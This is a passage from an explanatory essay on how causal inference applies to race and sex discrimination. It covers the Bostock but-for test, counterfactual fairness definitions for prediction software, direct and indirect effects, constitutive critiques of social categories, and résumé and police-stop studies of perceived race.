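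Tolbert uses "confounding" broadly, to include ambiguous treatments and failures of positivity (the lack of comparable people in both groups). He draws an awkward consequence from the philosopher Sally Haslanger's view that societies create races by placing groups in a hierarchy. The more thoroughly a society does this, the fewer members of the lower group reach privileged positions, and the harder it becomes to find people to compare. The effects of race would then be hardest to measure in the societies that best fit Haslanger's theory. Tolbert suggests that making causal inference easier is a reason, in addition to the moral ones, to reduce inequality between groups. But in a more equal society researchers would be measuring a different and presumably smaller effect, and they would still not know how large the old one had been.

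His first premise seems too strong. When Fisher suggested that genes might explain why smokers get lung cancer, nobody had measured those genes, and there were surely many other unmeasured differences between smokers and non-smokers. But it would be unreasonable to withhold judgment about smoking today for that reason. A long list of confounders does not settle whether they could plausibly account for the whole association, which is what matters. Daniel and colleagues also note that estimating the size of an effect often takes more assumptions than testing whether there is one, so we can doubt an estimate of the size without doubting that the effect exists.

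The second premise covers every possible outcome, so a single counterexample would refute it. Virginia once banned marriage between White people and people it classified as "colored". We can tell from the statute, without measuring any confounders, that a person's legal race affected whom they could marry. Tolbert could reply that this is an effect of legal classification, which is only one component of race. But many complaints of unfair treatment are about a component of that kind, and his agnosticism would not apply to them.

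### Causes and policies

Part of the dispute disappears once we accept that policy cannot change every cause. *Epidemiologic measures and policy formulation* (2005) describes the potential-outcomes theory as strictly a theory of the effects of actions, which does not capture every ordinary use of "cause". It gives the example of an earthquake. Nobody can prevent one, so researchers look for actions that would limit the damage, such as building stronger houses. They can do this without denying that earthquakes destroy houses.

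Pearce and Vandenbroucke, in *Types of causes* (2019), take a similar view of sex. They regard sexism, not sex, as the target for intervention, but they still count being female as a cause because some outcomes would have been different had the person not been female. Some researchers who use potential outcomes also study the effects of interventions that nobody can carry out. Daniel and colleagues cite a study of how many intensive-care patients would have died if none had caught an infection in the hospital, although no known measure prevents all such infections.

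The sides still disagree about whether an effect can be well defined before anyone has said how the cause would change. Pearl thinks it can, because his model defines the effect. Hernán thinks that without a specified intervention we don't know what the number means. The examples suggest that this depends on the variable. The effects of tire pressure hardly vary with how we change it, while the effects of BMI do vary with how we change it. Gender's effect on height is better defined than its effect on pay.

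They also disagree about what we lose by replacing a broad cause with narrower ones. According to Woodward's article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, theorists such as Holland and Rubin think that a claim about a cause nobody can manipulate becomes clearer if we replace it with claims about causes that someone could manipulate. For Eva, this would mean reporting 2,000 dollars for the word on her form and a separate figure for her upbringing. Pearl's supporters can object that a list of such figures may leave out the total of 7,000 dollars that being female from conception cost her. The list is more useful to a government deciding what to change, but the total better shows how much worse off she is. An employer who rejects the total as too vague would still have to explain the 2,000 dollars. Whether the firm should also answer for the other 5,000 depends on what we think it owes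 to applicants whom others have already held back.

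## Unfairness defined as an effect of group membership

US law forbids employers to reject an applicant because she is a woman, and a court can test whether an employer did so by asking what he would have done if she had been a man. Computer scientists have defined fair algorithms using the same kind of question. Holland's rule excludes these comparisons, so if he was right, judges and computer scientists have been defining unfairness by an effect that does not exist.

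### The but-for test

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 makes it unlawful to fire, refuse to hire or otherwise discriminate against someone "because of such individual's race, color, religion, sex, or national origin". In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for the US Supreme Court's majority that "because of" means *but-for causation*. Something is a but-for cause of an event if the event would not have happened without it. Gorsuch's test is to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". An event can have more than one but-for cause, as when two cars collide because one driver ran a red light and the other failed to signal, so an employer can't avoid liability just by naming another reason for the decision.

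The case combined three lawsuits. Clayton County, Georgia, fired Gerald Bostock, a child welfare advocate, after he joined a gay softball league. A skydiving company fired Donald Zarda days after he mentioned being gay, and a funeral home fired Aimee Stephens after she wrote that she planned to live and work as a woman. For the appeal, the employers accepted that they had fired these people for being gay or transgender, but denied that this was sex discrimination.

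An employer who fires all gay staff is following this rule:

| | Attracted to men | Attracted to women |
|---|---|---|
| Man | Loses the job | Keeps the job |
| Woman | Keeps the job | Loses the job |

Gorsuch compared a man attracted to men with a woman attracted to men. Only the man lost his job, so his sex was a but-for cause. According to *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, the dissenters compared the same man with a woman attracted to women. She would have lost her job too, so his sex made no difference in their comparison.

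Gorsuch and the dissenters can both say that they changed only the employee's sex. Gorsuch held fixed that the employee was attracted to men, while the dissenters held fixed that he was gay. As with the man married to a man, we have to decide which facts count as separate before we can change one at a time.

Gorsuch defends his choice by imagining an office party where a model employee introduces the manager to Susan, the employee's wife. If the firm has a policy of firing gay people, whether this employee keeps the job depends entirely on the employee's sex. The employers objected that a firm could apply the policy without learning anyone's sex, by asking applicants to tick a box if they are gay. Gorsuch replied that a firm could also ask applicants to tick a single box if they are "either black or Catholic", and nobody would think it had complied with the law by rejecting everyone who ticked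 it.

This is a good reply, because applicants have to consider their own sex to know whether to tick the box for gay people, which shows that the policy uses sex. But it does not explain why a ban on sex discrimination should cover a policy that is equally hard on gay men and gay women. Gorsuch relies on the word "individual" in the statute for that.

Suppose a firm has 100 men and 100 women, five of each are gay, and it fires all ten for being gay. Five percent of each group lose their jobs, so the group gap is zero. If we hold attraction fixed, the average effect of sex is also zero, but sex affects the outcome for each of the 200 employees. For example, the 95 straight men keep their jobs but would have lost them had they been women attracted to women. The Supreme Court held that equal treatment of the two groups is no defense. An employer who fires Hannah for not being feminine enough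 and Bob for not being masculine enough breaks the law in both cases. In an earlier case, an employer made women pay more into a pension fund because women live longer on average. The Court ruled against it because any one woman might die as early as a man.

The law therefore concerns the individual effect of an employee's sex, which we can never observe and which, according to Holland, isn't even defined.

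But-for causation also misses some cases. Suppose a manager would never hire a woman as a driver, and Eva applies without a driving license. He would have rejected a man without a license too, so her sex is not a but-for cause, even if he threw her application away as soon as he saw her name. Congress dealt with such cases in 1991 by allowing employees to win if sex was a "motivating factor" in the decision.

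Even when the counterfactual is easy to answer, the legal question can be hard. The Supreme Court's *West Virginia v. B. P. J.* (2026) concerned state laws that keep transgender girls off girls' school sports teams. Had the plaintiff been female at birth, she could have played. The majority accepted that the laws draw distinctions by sex, but upheld them because it thought separate teams serve safety and fair competition. In *The BPJ Majority Adopts the Bostock Dissenters' Methodology* (Dorf on Law, 2026), law professor Michael Dorf criticizes the majority for relying on what Congress expected when it passed the statute on sex discrimination in education. He also thinks the majority misunderstood what transgender status is when it denied that a rule based on "biological sex" discriminates by transgender status. Scheck and Raines advise employers in *Employment Implications of the Supreme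 Court's Decision Impacting Transgender Athletes* (2026) that the ruling leaves *Bostock* in force in the workplace.

### Counterfactual fairness

Banks and insurers use software to predict who will repay a loan or crash a car. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, say that a prediction about a person is fair if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. Write A for the protected attribute, X for the other things the software can observe, U for background factors that it can't observe, and Ŷ for the prediction. The prediction is *counterfactually fair* if, for everyone with A = a and X = x,

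P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every possible prediction y and every value a′ that A could take. The arrow in A←a′ means setting A to a′, as the do-operator does. Both sides of the equation are about the same person. The left side is the chance that she gets prediction y as she is, and the right side is the chance that she would have got it as a member of the other group.

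Kusner and colleagues illustrate this with car insurance. Aggressive people have more accidents and also prefer red cars. Members of one race prefer red cars too, but are no more aggressive than anyone else. To put invented numbers on this, suppose we score cars for redness, and

redness = aggression + 2 × group

where "group" is 1 for members of that race and 0 for everyone else. Grace is a member, and her car scores 5. We can work out what would have happened had she not been a member in three steps:

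1. Use what we know about Grace to infer her background. Her aggression must be 5 − 2 = 3.
2. Set "group" to 0.
3. Recalculate everything that depends on it. Her car would have scored 3.

If an insurer ignores race and charges 100 dollars per point of redness, Grace pays 500 dollars but would have paid 300 had she belonged to the other group, which is unfair by the definition. An insurer that uses race to subtract 2 points for members of Grace's group before multiplying by 100 charges her 300 dollars either way. Hiding race from the software can therefore make its predictions less fair.

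This result depends on what stays fixed. Kusner and colleagues hold fixed only what does not causally depend on the attribute, so Grace's aggression stays the same and her car changes. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey of the field, instead describes the definition as changing race or gender while keeping all other attributes constant. Grace then keeps her red car, and the first insurer charges her 500 dollars whatever her race. His prices therefore count as fair under the survey's version and unfair under Kusner and colleagues' version, much as the two comparisons in *Bostock* led to opposite conclusions.

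The definition implies that a prediction is fair if it uses only variables that the attribute does not affect. Suppose prejudiced employers refuse to hire members of some group, who then default on their loans because they have no income. Group membership is a cause of default, so a bank that predicted every default perfectly would be treating the group unfairly by the definition. Kusner and colleagues accept this because they want predictions that do not carry past injustice forward. A banker might reply that he isn't responsible for what employers did. In Eva's case, if the attribute is being male from conception, the firm has to make her the offer it would have made had she been male, which means making up the whole 7,000 dollars. If the attribute is the word on her form, the firm has to make up only 2,000. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) makes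 the general point that we have to choose which counterfactual worlds to consider before we can apply the definition.

Some researchers doubt that the counterfactual adds much to *demographic parity*, a simpler standard that requires only that predictions have the same distribution in each group. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that any algorithm that is counterfactually fair also satisfies demographic parity, and that any algorithm that satisfies demographic parity can be trivially modified to be counterfactually fair. If so, anyone who shares Holland's doubts could drop the counterfactual and compare the predictions across groups. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) disputes the equivalence.

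When the attribute has no confounders, counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity. The groups are then alike in everything that came before the attribute, so predictions that the attribute doesn't affect will be distributed alike too. But English-learner status has confounders. In the earlier example, immigration history alone produced a 16-point gap between English learners and other students. Software that predicts each student's score from immigration history is counterfactually fair with respect to English-learner status, because that status doesn't affect when a family immigrated. Yet its predictions reproduce the gap, so it fails demographic parity. Kusner and colleagues would say that anyone who finds these predictions unfair should treat immigration history as a protected attribute too.

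Demographic parity can also hide unfairness to individuals. A firm that hires the best half of its male applicants and the worst half of its female applicants satisfies demographic parity, but a talented woman loses a job she would have got as a man. Rosenblatt and Witter recommend preserving the order of individuals within each group, which would rule out this way of hiring.

### Direct and indirect effects

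Both definitions can condemn too much if we count every effect of group membership as unfair. A hospital that rejects applicants without medical training may reject more women than men because medical schools once preferred men, and many people would not call the hospital unfair. Pearl therefore distinguishes two routes from group to hiring, in a diagram that Weinberger uses to discuss race:

- group → qualifications → hiring
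- group → hiring

The first is an *indirect* effect, which runs through a mediator, and the second is a *direct* effect. Suppose a firm's applicants look like this, and nothing confounds any of the arrows:

| | Share with the qualification | Chance of a job with it | Chance of a job without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 60% | 80% | 20% |
| Women | 40% | 60% | 10% |

The firm hires 56 percent of the men and 30 percent of the women, so the total effect is 26 percentage points. How much of this is direct depends on the question we ask.

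The *controlled direct effect* compares men and women after giving everyone the same qualifications. It is 20 points if everyone has the qualification and 10 points if nobody does. The *natural direct effect* leaves each woman with the qualifications she has, but imagines the firm treating her as a man. Write Y(s, q) for the hiring result when the firm treats the applicant as sex s with qualifications q, and Q(s) for the qualifications that the applicant would have had as sex s. With m for male and f for female, the effect is

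E[Y(m, Q(f))] − E[Y(f, Q(f))]

The firm would then hire 44 percent of the women and not 30, which is a direct effect of 14 points. The *natural indirect effect* does the reverse. It gives women the qualifications they would have had as men, while the firm goes on treating them as women:

E[Y(f, Q(m))] − E[Y(f, Q(f))]

The firm would hire 40 percent of them, so the indirect effect is 10 points. The two effects add up to 24 points. The other 2 points arise because the qualification improves a man's chances more than a woman's.

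We cannot tell from these numbers which route is unfair. In graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, 44 percent of male applicants and 35 percent of female applicants were admitted. The gap vanished within departments, because women had applied more often to departments with many applicants for each place. Pearl treats the direct effect of sex as intentional discrimination and the choice of department as a mediator, so on his account the figures give little sign of discrimination. But if the university had given those departments fewer places because it thought subjects popular with women mattered less, the indirect route would look much more unfair, even though the causal diagram would have the same arrows.

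One approach is to list the variables that excuse a difference. Suk calls such a variable a *resolving mediator* and gives the example of ability in testing. *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022) includes "no unresolved discrimination" among its causal definitions. This definition in effect requires every route from group to decision to run through a resolving mediator. In the hiring example, the qualification would resolve the 10-point indirect effect if it were a nursing certificate and the job were nursing, but not if it were golf club membership. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what nurses do, which the diagram does not show.

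The direct effect also depends on how many variables we include in the diagram. Phenomenal World's *Direct Effects* (2020), an essay on measuring racial discrimination, points out that almost any direct effect becomes indirect when we look more closely at how it works. Suppose a researcher adds "impression at interview" to the hiring diagram and finds that it carries 9 of the 14 points. The direct effect falls to 5 points, although the researcher has found nothing that excuses the firm. If the interviewers admired confidence in men and disliked it in women, those 9 points are still discrimination, but the diagram now counts them as an indirect effect.

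The essay discusses a similar problem in policing. A 2018 report from the National Academy of Sciences warned that an officer who stops a Black pedestrian and not a White one may be responding to nervous behavior. Treating suspicion as a separate variable assumes that officers' perceptions of it are distinct from their perceptions of race. Some researchers hope to avoid such choices by controlling for everything except racial hostility and attributing whatever effect remains to hostility. But that effect could come from anything they left out of the diagram, so they need other evidence to identify its cause.

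### Categories made of practices

Some critics think this difficulty comes from a mistake about what race and sex are. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that practices such as slavery, immigration law and segregated housing formed American racial categories and made skin color a marker of status, and that the word "race" refers to that status. She concludes that we should not define discrimination as the effect of changing someone's race while holding everything else fixed, because that would hold fixed much of what race is.

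Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, apply the argument to causal diagrams, starting with religion. Attending Sunday Mass and believing in the Resurrection are part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is, so a diagram with arrows from "Catholic" to each of them would wrongly treat them as effects of being Catholic. Their relation to Catholicism is *constitutive*, like that of hydrogen and oxygen to water. If all Catholics stopped going to Mass and went to a synagogue on Saturdays, it would be odd to say that Catholicism had stayed the same and merely lost one of its effects. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think the association of mathematics with men in the Berkeley case is likewise part of what sex is as a social category.

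A causal diagram has to be *modular*, which means that we could alter one mechanism and leave the others working as before. The objection depends on this requirement. We can set it out for sex as follows:

1. A causal diagram can show a category and a practice as separate variables only if we could change one without thereby changing the other.
2. Sex, as a social category, consists partly of practices and meanings, such as who usually studies mathematics.
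3. So changing those practices would change the category itself.
4. So a causal diagram cannot show the category and those practices as separate variables.
5. We need separate variables to divide the effect of sex into direct and indirect parts.
6. So we cannot define discrimination as the direct effect of sex.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument differs from Holland's because they object to treating race and gender as properties of a person at all.

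They defend premise 2 by asking why we care about sex discrimination. An admissions officer might reject people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. The earlobes affect the outcome, and the officer is behaving badly, but this isn't the kind of wrong that discrimination laws exist to prevent. It would become that kind of wrong if everyone steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics and toward the humanities. They argue that the wrong therefore depends on the practices surrounding a trait, and that a variable for the trait alone omits those practices.

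Kohler-Hausmann argues that "discriminatory" is what the philosopher Bernard Williams called a *thick* ethical concept. Like "chivalrous", it describes an action and judges it at once. We can't apply it without knowing how a society works and having a view about what is wrong with it. On her definition, an action is discriminatory if it acts on or reproduces some aspect of a social category in a morally objectionable way. She does not offer a new test for finding such actions, and says that nobody could offer one without a prior theory of justice.

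The earlobe example is convincing, but it shows only that an effect of sex is not enough to count as discrimination. It gives no reason to doubt that sex has an effect. Congress decided in 1964 which categories to put in the statute, and it did not include earlobes. Once a legislature has made that moral judgment, a court can ask the narrower question of whether the applicant's sex changed the result.

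Step 3 is also less damaging to claims about one person than it may seem. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann allow that someone can be Catholic and never go to Mass. They are talking about the category in society, and Mass remains a Catholic practice whether or not one woman attends. When we ask what a firm would have done had Eva been a man, we imagine changing one applicant, which would leave the social meaning of being a woman as it was. The same is true of an average effect, since we can compute it by imagining one such change at a time. The objection is much stronger against questions like "How would Berkeley treat women in a world where as many women as men applied to study mathematics?" In that world "woman" might well mean something else to an admissions committee, and we might learn little from the answer about how the committee behaves in this one.

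### Weinberger's reply

Weinberger accepts that race is a social construct, but denies that this makes it identical to the ways it shows itself. He compares race to the authenticity of a painting. An original can sell for far more than a forgery that looks almost the same, and only social conventions explain why. Yet authenticity is not the same as a certificate of authenticity. We can't turn a forgery into an original and compare the prices, but we can list an original as a forgery and see whether bids fall. If they did, that would be evidence that authenticity affects price, because outside the experiment certificates usually go with authentic paintings.

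Weinberger also discusses Kohler-Hausmann's example of a society in which Royals wear purple capes and carry sticks, and Non-Royals step off the sidewalk to let them pass. She argues that an anthropologist who studied the effect of capes on pedestrians would miss the point, since people make way for Royals, not for capes. He agrees that the cape doesn't explain why Royals have privileges. But if we weren't sure whether pedestrians treated the two groups differently, we could give a Non-Royal a cape and a stick and see who steps aside. Experiments that vary the names on résumés use the same logic.

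He adds that we need such tests, because a person's claim of racial discrimination is weaker when she would have been treated the same if she had been of another race. That is usually true, but Eva's application without a driving license is an exception.

Weinberger's reply works best where a category has a few clear signs. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* objects that he has to count everything that might be part of race, including a person's schooling and social position, as a mere sign of it. This leaves a "thin" view, on which race is just appearance and ancestry. Defenders of premise 2 hold a "thick" view, on which social facts about a person help make up their race, so he has rejected their premise without showing what would follow if it were true.

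### Two models in place of one

In their paper on causal abstraction, Milan Mossé, Kara Schechtman, Frederick Eberhardt and Thomas Icard grant the thick view and try to show that race can still be a cause. They do this by putting the category and its parts in two separate models.

They start with a bird that researchers have trained to peck at anything red. When it pecks at a crimson card, we can say it pecked because the card was crimson, or because the card was red. Both claims are true, but we shouldn't draw an arrow from "red" to "crimson", because nobody can change a card from red to blue without changing its shade. So we draw one diagram in which shade causes pecking and another in which color does. An *alignment* connects the two diagrams by assigning each shade to a color, such as crimson and scarlet to red, and cyan and turquoise to blue.

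The alignment is *causally consistent* if changing the shade and then translating the result into colors always gives the same answer as translating first and then changing the color. It is consistent for this bird, because every change from a red shade to a blue one stops the pecking. If the bird pecked at scarlet but not at crimson, the effect of "red" would depend on the shade, and the simpler diagram would be misleading.

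For race, the detailed model contains features such as ancestry, appearance, name and schooling, and the alignment assigns each combination of them to a race. The claim that race caused a rejection then means that some change in these features, large enough to amount to a change of race, would have changed the result. Modularity has to hold within each model, but not between them. According to the paper, a feature can be part of what makes up someone's race even if changing that feature alone would not change their race. This is its answer to the worry that people could change race by moving to another neighborhood.

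Race is unlikely to be as tidy as color. Suppose that changing an applicant's name from Greg to Jamal lowers his chance of an interview by 4 percentage points, and changing his university from Harvard to Howard, which is historically Black, lowers it by 1 point. If we count each as a change of race, the effect of race is 4 points or 1 point, depending on which change we make. The paper acknowledges that someone has to decide how to combine such numbers and that this is partly a moral decision. It leaves open whether any alignment for race is even roughly consistent across settings. This is the old problem of several versions of one treatment, as with total cholesterol, though researchers who use an alignment at least have to say which versions they mean.

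The framework also helps show what divided the judges in *Bostock*. In one model, gender has two values, and being gay is a separate variable that we should hold fixed. A gay employee is then fired whether he or she is a man or a woman, as the dissenters said. In another model, gender has four values, because men and women can each conform to the norms for their sex or not, and having a male partner is one way for a man not to conform. Changing a gay man from "nonconforming man" to "conforming man" saves his job, so gender caused the firing. This supports Gorsuch's conclusion for a different reason, since he assumed for the sake of argument that sex was purely biological.

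Under either of two models, we can again claim that race caused a rejection, but there is less support for the claim that race caused it directly. If schooling is part of race, the simpler model can't also treat it as a mediator between race and hiring, so Pearl's direct and indirect routes become one. In the more detailed model, we can still separate the effect of a name from the effect of a school. Anyone who excuses the employer for caring about schools but not for caring about names has to defend that distinction on its merits.

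The paper also distinguishes two meanings of the claim that a category caused an outcome. Oona's parents don't let her watch *Game of Thrones* because she is a child. This could mean that they would have let her watch it if she had been an adult, or if the norms of childhood had been different. For race, the paper calls the first *attribute discrimination* and the second *norm discrimination*. Both are counterfactual claims, and both could apply to Eva. Suppose a firm rejects everyone it expects to take a long parental leave, and assumes that any woman of Eva's age will. It would have hired her if she had been a man, or if she had been a woman in a society where fathers took as much leave as mothers. A court can order the firm to stop using the assumption, but the assumption won't become false unless families change how they share the work.

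## Experiments that change the group a decision-maker perceives

Eva's employer offered her 40,000 dollars but would have offered 42,000 if her application form had said "male". For this comparison to make sense, only the employer's belief about Eva has to change, not Eva herself. Many researchers who study discrimination therefore now ask what would have happened if the employer had thought she was a man, instead of what would have happened if she had been one. The cause they study is her *perceived group*, the group a decision-maker believes she belongs to.

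### Perception as a treatment

In 2011, Greiner and Rubin proposed treating a decision-maker's perception of race or sex as the treatment, in place of race or sex itself. They used studies of the death penalty as their examples. An experimenter can change an employer's impression of an applicant's race, for instance by changing the name on a résumé, even though the experimenter can't change the applicant's race.

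Greiner (2006), in *Causation and Manipulation, V*, still treats the applicant or the defendant as the unit, and imagines changing how a particular firm or jury perceives that person. Leavitt's unit, one prosecutor reading one file, seems better, since the prosecutor is the one exposed to the treatment. If e is an encounter of this kind, the effect of perceived sex is

Y_m(e) − Y_f(e)

where Y_m(e) is the decision if the decision-maker takes the person for a man, and Y_f(e) is the decision if the decision-maker takes the person for a woman. Even Holland's rule allows this, because the same encounter could have gone either way.

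Greiner and Rubin, as quoted by Weinberger, date the treatment from "the moment the decider first perceives a unit's race". Whether a variable comes before or after the treatment therefore depends on whose decision we are studying. Suppose that in a murder case, a prosecutor chooses the charge and a jury later chooses the sentence. In a study of the jury, the charge comes before the treatment, so researchers should compare defendants who faced the same charge. But in a study of whether the prosecutor sought the death penalty, the charge may result from how the prosecutor saw the defendant, and adjusting for it could hide the bias. Greiner says this distinction sometimes decides entire lawsuits.

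Greiner also says that the approach works only when we can identify a specific actor, such as a sentencing jury or a firm that someone has sued. Treating all employers in the United States as one actor does not work, because they have no common moment of first perception and what one employer thinks of a worker affects what the next one sees on her résumé. He concludes that the method cannot measure the effect of gender on salaries nationwide or the effect of a candidate's race on who wins an election. A survey experiment can still measure how voters judge a candidate they take to be Hispanic, but an election result also depends on who ran and who gave them money.

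### Résumés with different names

For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent 4,870 invented résumés in response to more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers in 2001 and 2002. They randomly gave half the résumés White-sounding names, such as Emily Walsh, and the other half Black-sounding names, such as Jamal Jones. Most employers received a pair of stronger résumés and a pair of weaker ones, and one résumé in each pair had a Black-sounding name.

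| | Callbacks, weaker résumés | Callbacks, stronger résumés | Callbacks, all résumés |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-sounding names | 8.50% | 10.79% | 9.65% |
| Black-sounding names | 6.19% | 6.70% | 6.45% |

The overall gap is 3.2 percentage points, about as much as an applicant would gain from eight more years of experience. Names were assigned to résumés at random, so differences in qualifications can't explain the gap. Earlier studies had sent pairs of trained actors to job interviews, but the actors knew the purpose of the study and may have differed in ways the researchers missed.

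Bertrand and Mullainathan also stress that a stronger résumé helped White-sounding names more, but this finding is less certain. The gains were 2.3 points for White-sounding names and 0.5 for Black-sounding ones, and with samples of this size, the 1.8-point difference could easily be due to chance.

The experiment measured only callbacks, so it doesn't show how much the names would have affected hiring or pay. It also can't be used to identify which employers discriminated. About 8 percent favored the White-sounding names and 3.5 percent favored the Black-sounding ones, but an employer who called back only an applicant with a White-sounding name may have preferred the rest of that applicant's résumé.

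Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, avoided this problem by applying to the same companies repeatedly. They sent over 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US firms, covering up to 125 entry-level jobs per firm, each in a different county. Employers contacted about 24 percent of applicants within 30 days, and a distinctively Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points. That is 9 percent of the contact rate for Black names, compared with about 50 percent in the earlier experiment. Kline and colleagues suggest that very large employers may be less biased. Their applicants also got far more responses overall than those in the earlier experiment.

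The fifth of firms that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost to discrimination. Kline and colleagues identified 23 firms as discriminating against Black names, using a method that should wrongly include only about one firm in a list of that length.

They also varied the applicants' apparent sex, and found no significant average difference in how often firms contacted men and women. But the gap differed across firms, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points. An average of zero and a standard deviation of 2.7 would result if half of all firms contacted men 2.7 points more often than women and the other half did the reverse. The actual pattern was less regular, but some firms did favor men and others favored women. A woman who applies to a firm that prefers men gains little from another firm's preference for women unless she also applies there.

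### The same person in two guises

Nobody real applied for those jobs. Other studies start with a real person and compare how people treat them under different perceptions.

In a *matched-guise* experiment, listeners hear one bilingual speaker in two languages and believe that they are hearing two people. In the classic example, published by the psychologist Wallace Lambert and his colleagues in 1960, students in Montreal heard recordings of bilingual men reading the same passage in French and in English. Both English-speaking and French-speaking students judged the men, on average, to be taller and more intelligent when they spoke English. Since the same men spoke in both recordings, the students must have been relying on what they associated with each language.

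The method is useful for studying first language, which nobody can assign after early childhood. An experimenter can assign a listener's belief about a speaker's first language by choosing which recording to play. Comparing recordings isolates the effect of that belief less well than comparing two names, because the recordings also sound different and a speaker may read more fluently in one language than in the other. A listener may also dislike the sound of French without having anything against French speakers.

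Gera and Pierson (2024), in *Testing for racial bias using inconsistent perceptions of race*, found a comparison of this kind in police records. State patrol officers in Arizona, Colorado and Texas record the race they perceive when they stop a driver, and they don't always agree. Gera and Pierson found 54,170 drivers whom officers had recorded as White at one stop and Hispanic at another, with 157,755 stops in all. They used this equation:

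y_it = α_i + βX_it + δr_it + ε_it

Here y_it is 1 if police searched driver i at stop t, and r_it is 1 if the officer perceived the driver as Hispanic. The term α_i captures everything about the driver that stays the same between stops, X_it covers circumstances that change, such as the time of day, and ε_it is whatever remains. The coefficient δ is the effect of the officer's perception on the probability of a search. Gera and Pierson estimate it at 0.4 percentage points, which is large given that police search only 1.7 percent of these drivers.

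Officers' perceptions of drivers were not randomly assigned, so something else could account for the difference. For example, some officers might search more people and also perceive more people as Hispanic. But the estimate hardly changed when Gera and Pierson controlled for the individual officer, or for the place and time of the stop.

Timing is a harder problem. An officer who has already searched a driver may be more inclined to write down "Hispanic", in which case the search caused the perception. Gera and Pierson think this is less likely because people judge race very quickly, and they point out that it would also be a worrying kind of bias. If it did happen, δ would not be the effect of perceived race on searches. Résumé experiments avoid this problem because the experimenter prints the name before sending the résumé.

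### From the name to the group

An employer may not notice a name, or may infer the wrong race from it. Bertrand and Mullainathan picked names that were distinctively White or Black on Massachusetts birth certificates, then asked 30 people in Chicago about each one. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, which many people did not recognize as Black names. Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, found that people are less likely to perceive a name as Black if it is more popular with highly educated Black mothers, like Jalen or Nia, than if it is a name like DaShawn or Tanisha. The size of the gap in a résumé experiment may therefore depend on which names the researchers used.

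Rose (2022), in *A Constructivist Perspective on Empirical Discrimination Research*, argues that researchers need to measure how far a cue changes the race people perceive. Suppose that 80 percent of employers who read "Lakisha" take her to be Black, and that 5 percent of those who read "Emily" do (invented figures). The name then changes the perception in 75 percent of encounters, and the effect of the perception is

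3.2 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 4.3 percentage points

The studies of English learners near a pass mark used the same division. In the name experiments, it works only if the name affects callbacks solely by changing the race that employers perceive.

Names may also suggest social class. *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* (Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues, 2022) reports five surveys in which 11,530 people judged 1,000 combinations of first and last names. On average, respondents expected people with Black names to have less education and income than people with White or Asian names, and people with Hispanic names to have less still. In one survey, respondents were told the person's education. They still placed people with Black names in a lower class than people with White names and the same degree, though the gap was much smaller when the degree came from an Ivy League university.

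Bertrand and Mullainathan considered whether employers were really reacting to class. If they were, names that are common among poorer families should do worse. Using the share of mothers who had finished high school as a measure of class, they found no sign of this. About 74 percent of the mothers of Jamals had finished high school, compared with 53 percent of the mothers of Leroys, yet Leroy had the higher callback rate (9.4 percent against 6.6). A better address might also have helped Black-sounding names more than White-sounding ones if it had reassured employers about class, but it didn't.

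This test has only eight or nine names in each group and about 70 résumés for each male name, so chance could have produced the ranking. Crabtree and colleagues add that birth records are a poor guide to what people infer from a name, since Americans often misjudge the economic facts. An employer may not know, for example, how much schooling the mothers of men named Leroy typically had.

Still, a class association does not always undermine the conclusion about race. It could arise in two ways:

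- name → perceived race → perceived class → callback
- name → perceived class → callback

On the first route, an employer thinks "she is Black, so she is probably poor", and the applicant loses the callback because of her perceived race. Gera and Pierson call the similar inference that a driver is more likely to be carrying contraband because he is Hispanic *statistical discrimination*, and say that it is generally illegal. On the second route, the employer thinks that people called Tanisha tend to be poor, and would think so whatever race he took the applicant to be. Only this second route would make 4.3 points the wrong answer. The surveys show that names signal both race and class, but they don't measure how much of the association with class depends on perceived race.

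### A society with one employer

Marcellesi objects to replacing race with perceived race even when the cue works perfectly. He imagines a society with two racial groups, A and B, and a single employer who sets every wage. As earn 30 percent less than Bs in equivalent jobs, although the two groups are alike in education, experience, effort and everything else that affects pay. The employer believes that an A's work is worth 30 percent less.

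People would ordinarily say that a worker in group A earns less because she belongs to that group. Greiner and Rubin instead attribute her lower pay to her employer's perception that she belongs to it. Marcellesi raises three objections to their view.

Marcellesi first asks why the argument should stop at race. An employer responds to a worker's experience only as the employer perceives it, so by the same reasoning experience isn't a cause of wages either. The premise is true, since a false résumé can mislead an employer. But experience can still be a cause of wages, because having worked somewhere usually explains why an employer believes that you did. Greiner and Rubin also have a reason for treating race differently that Marcellesi doesn't discuss here. Moving from race to perceived race gives the treatment a date, which experience usually has already.

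Next, he asks whose perception matters when there are many employers and the As earn 30 percent less only on average. It could be the perception of all the employers together, or only of those who undervalue As. Greiner and Rubin acknowledge this difficulty. It is manageable for callbacks, because a researcher can define an effect for each encounter and average the effects, as Kline and colleagues in effect did for 108 firms. It is much harder to handle for wages across a country. If every employer had always perceived an A worker as a B, she would have had different jobs and learned different skills, and looking at each encounter separately leaves that out.

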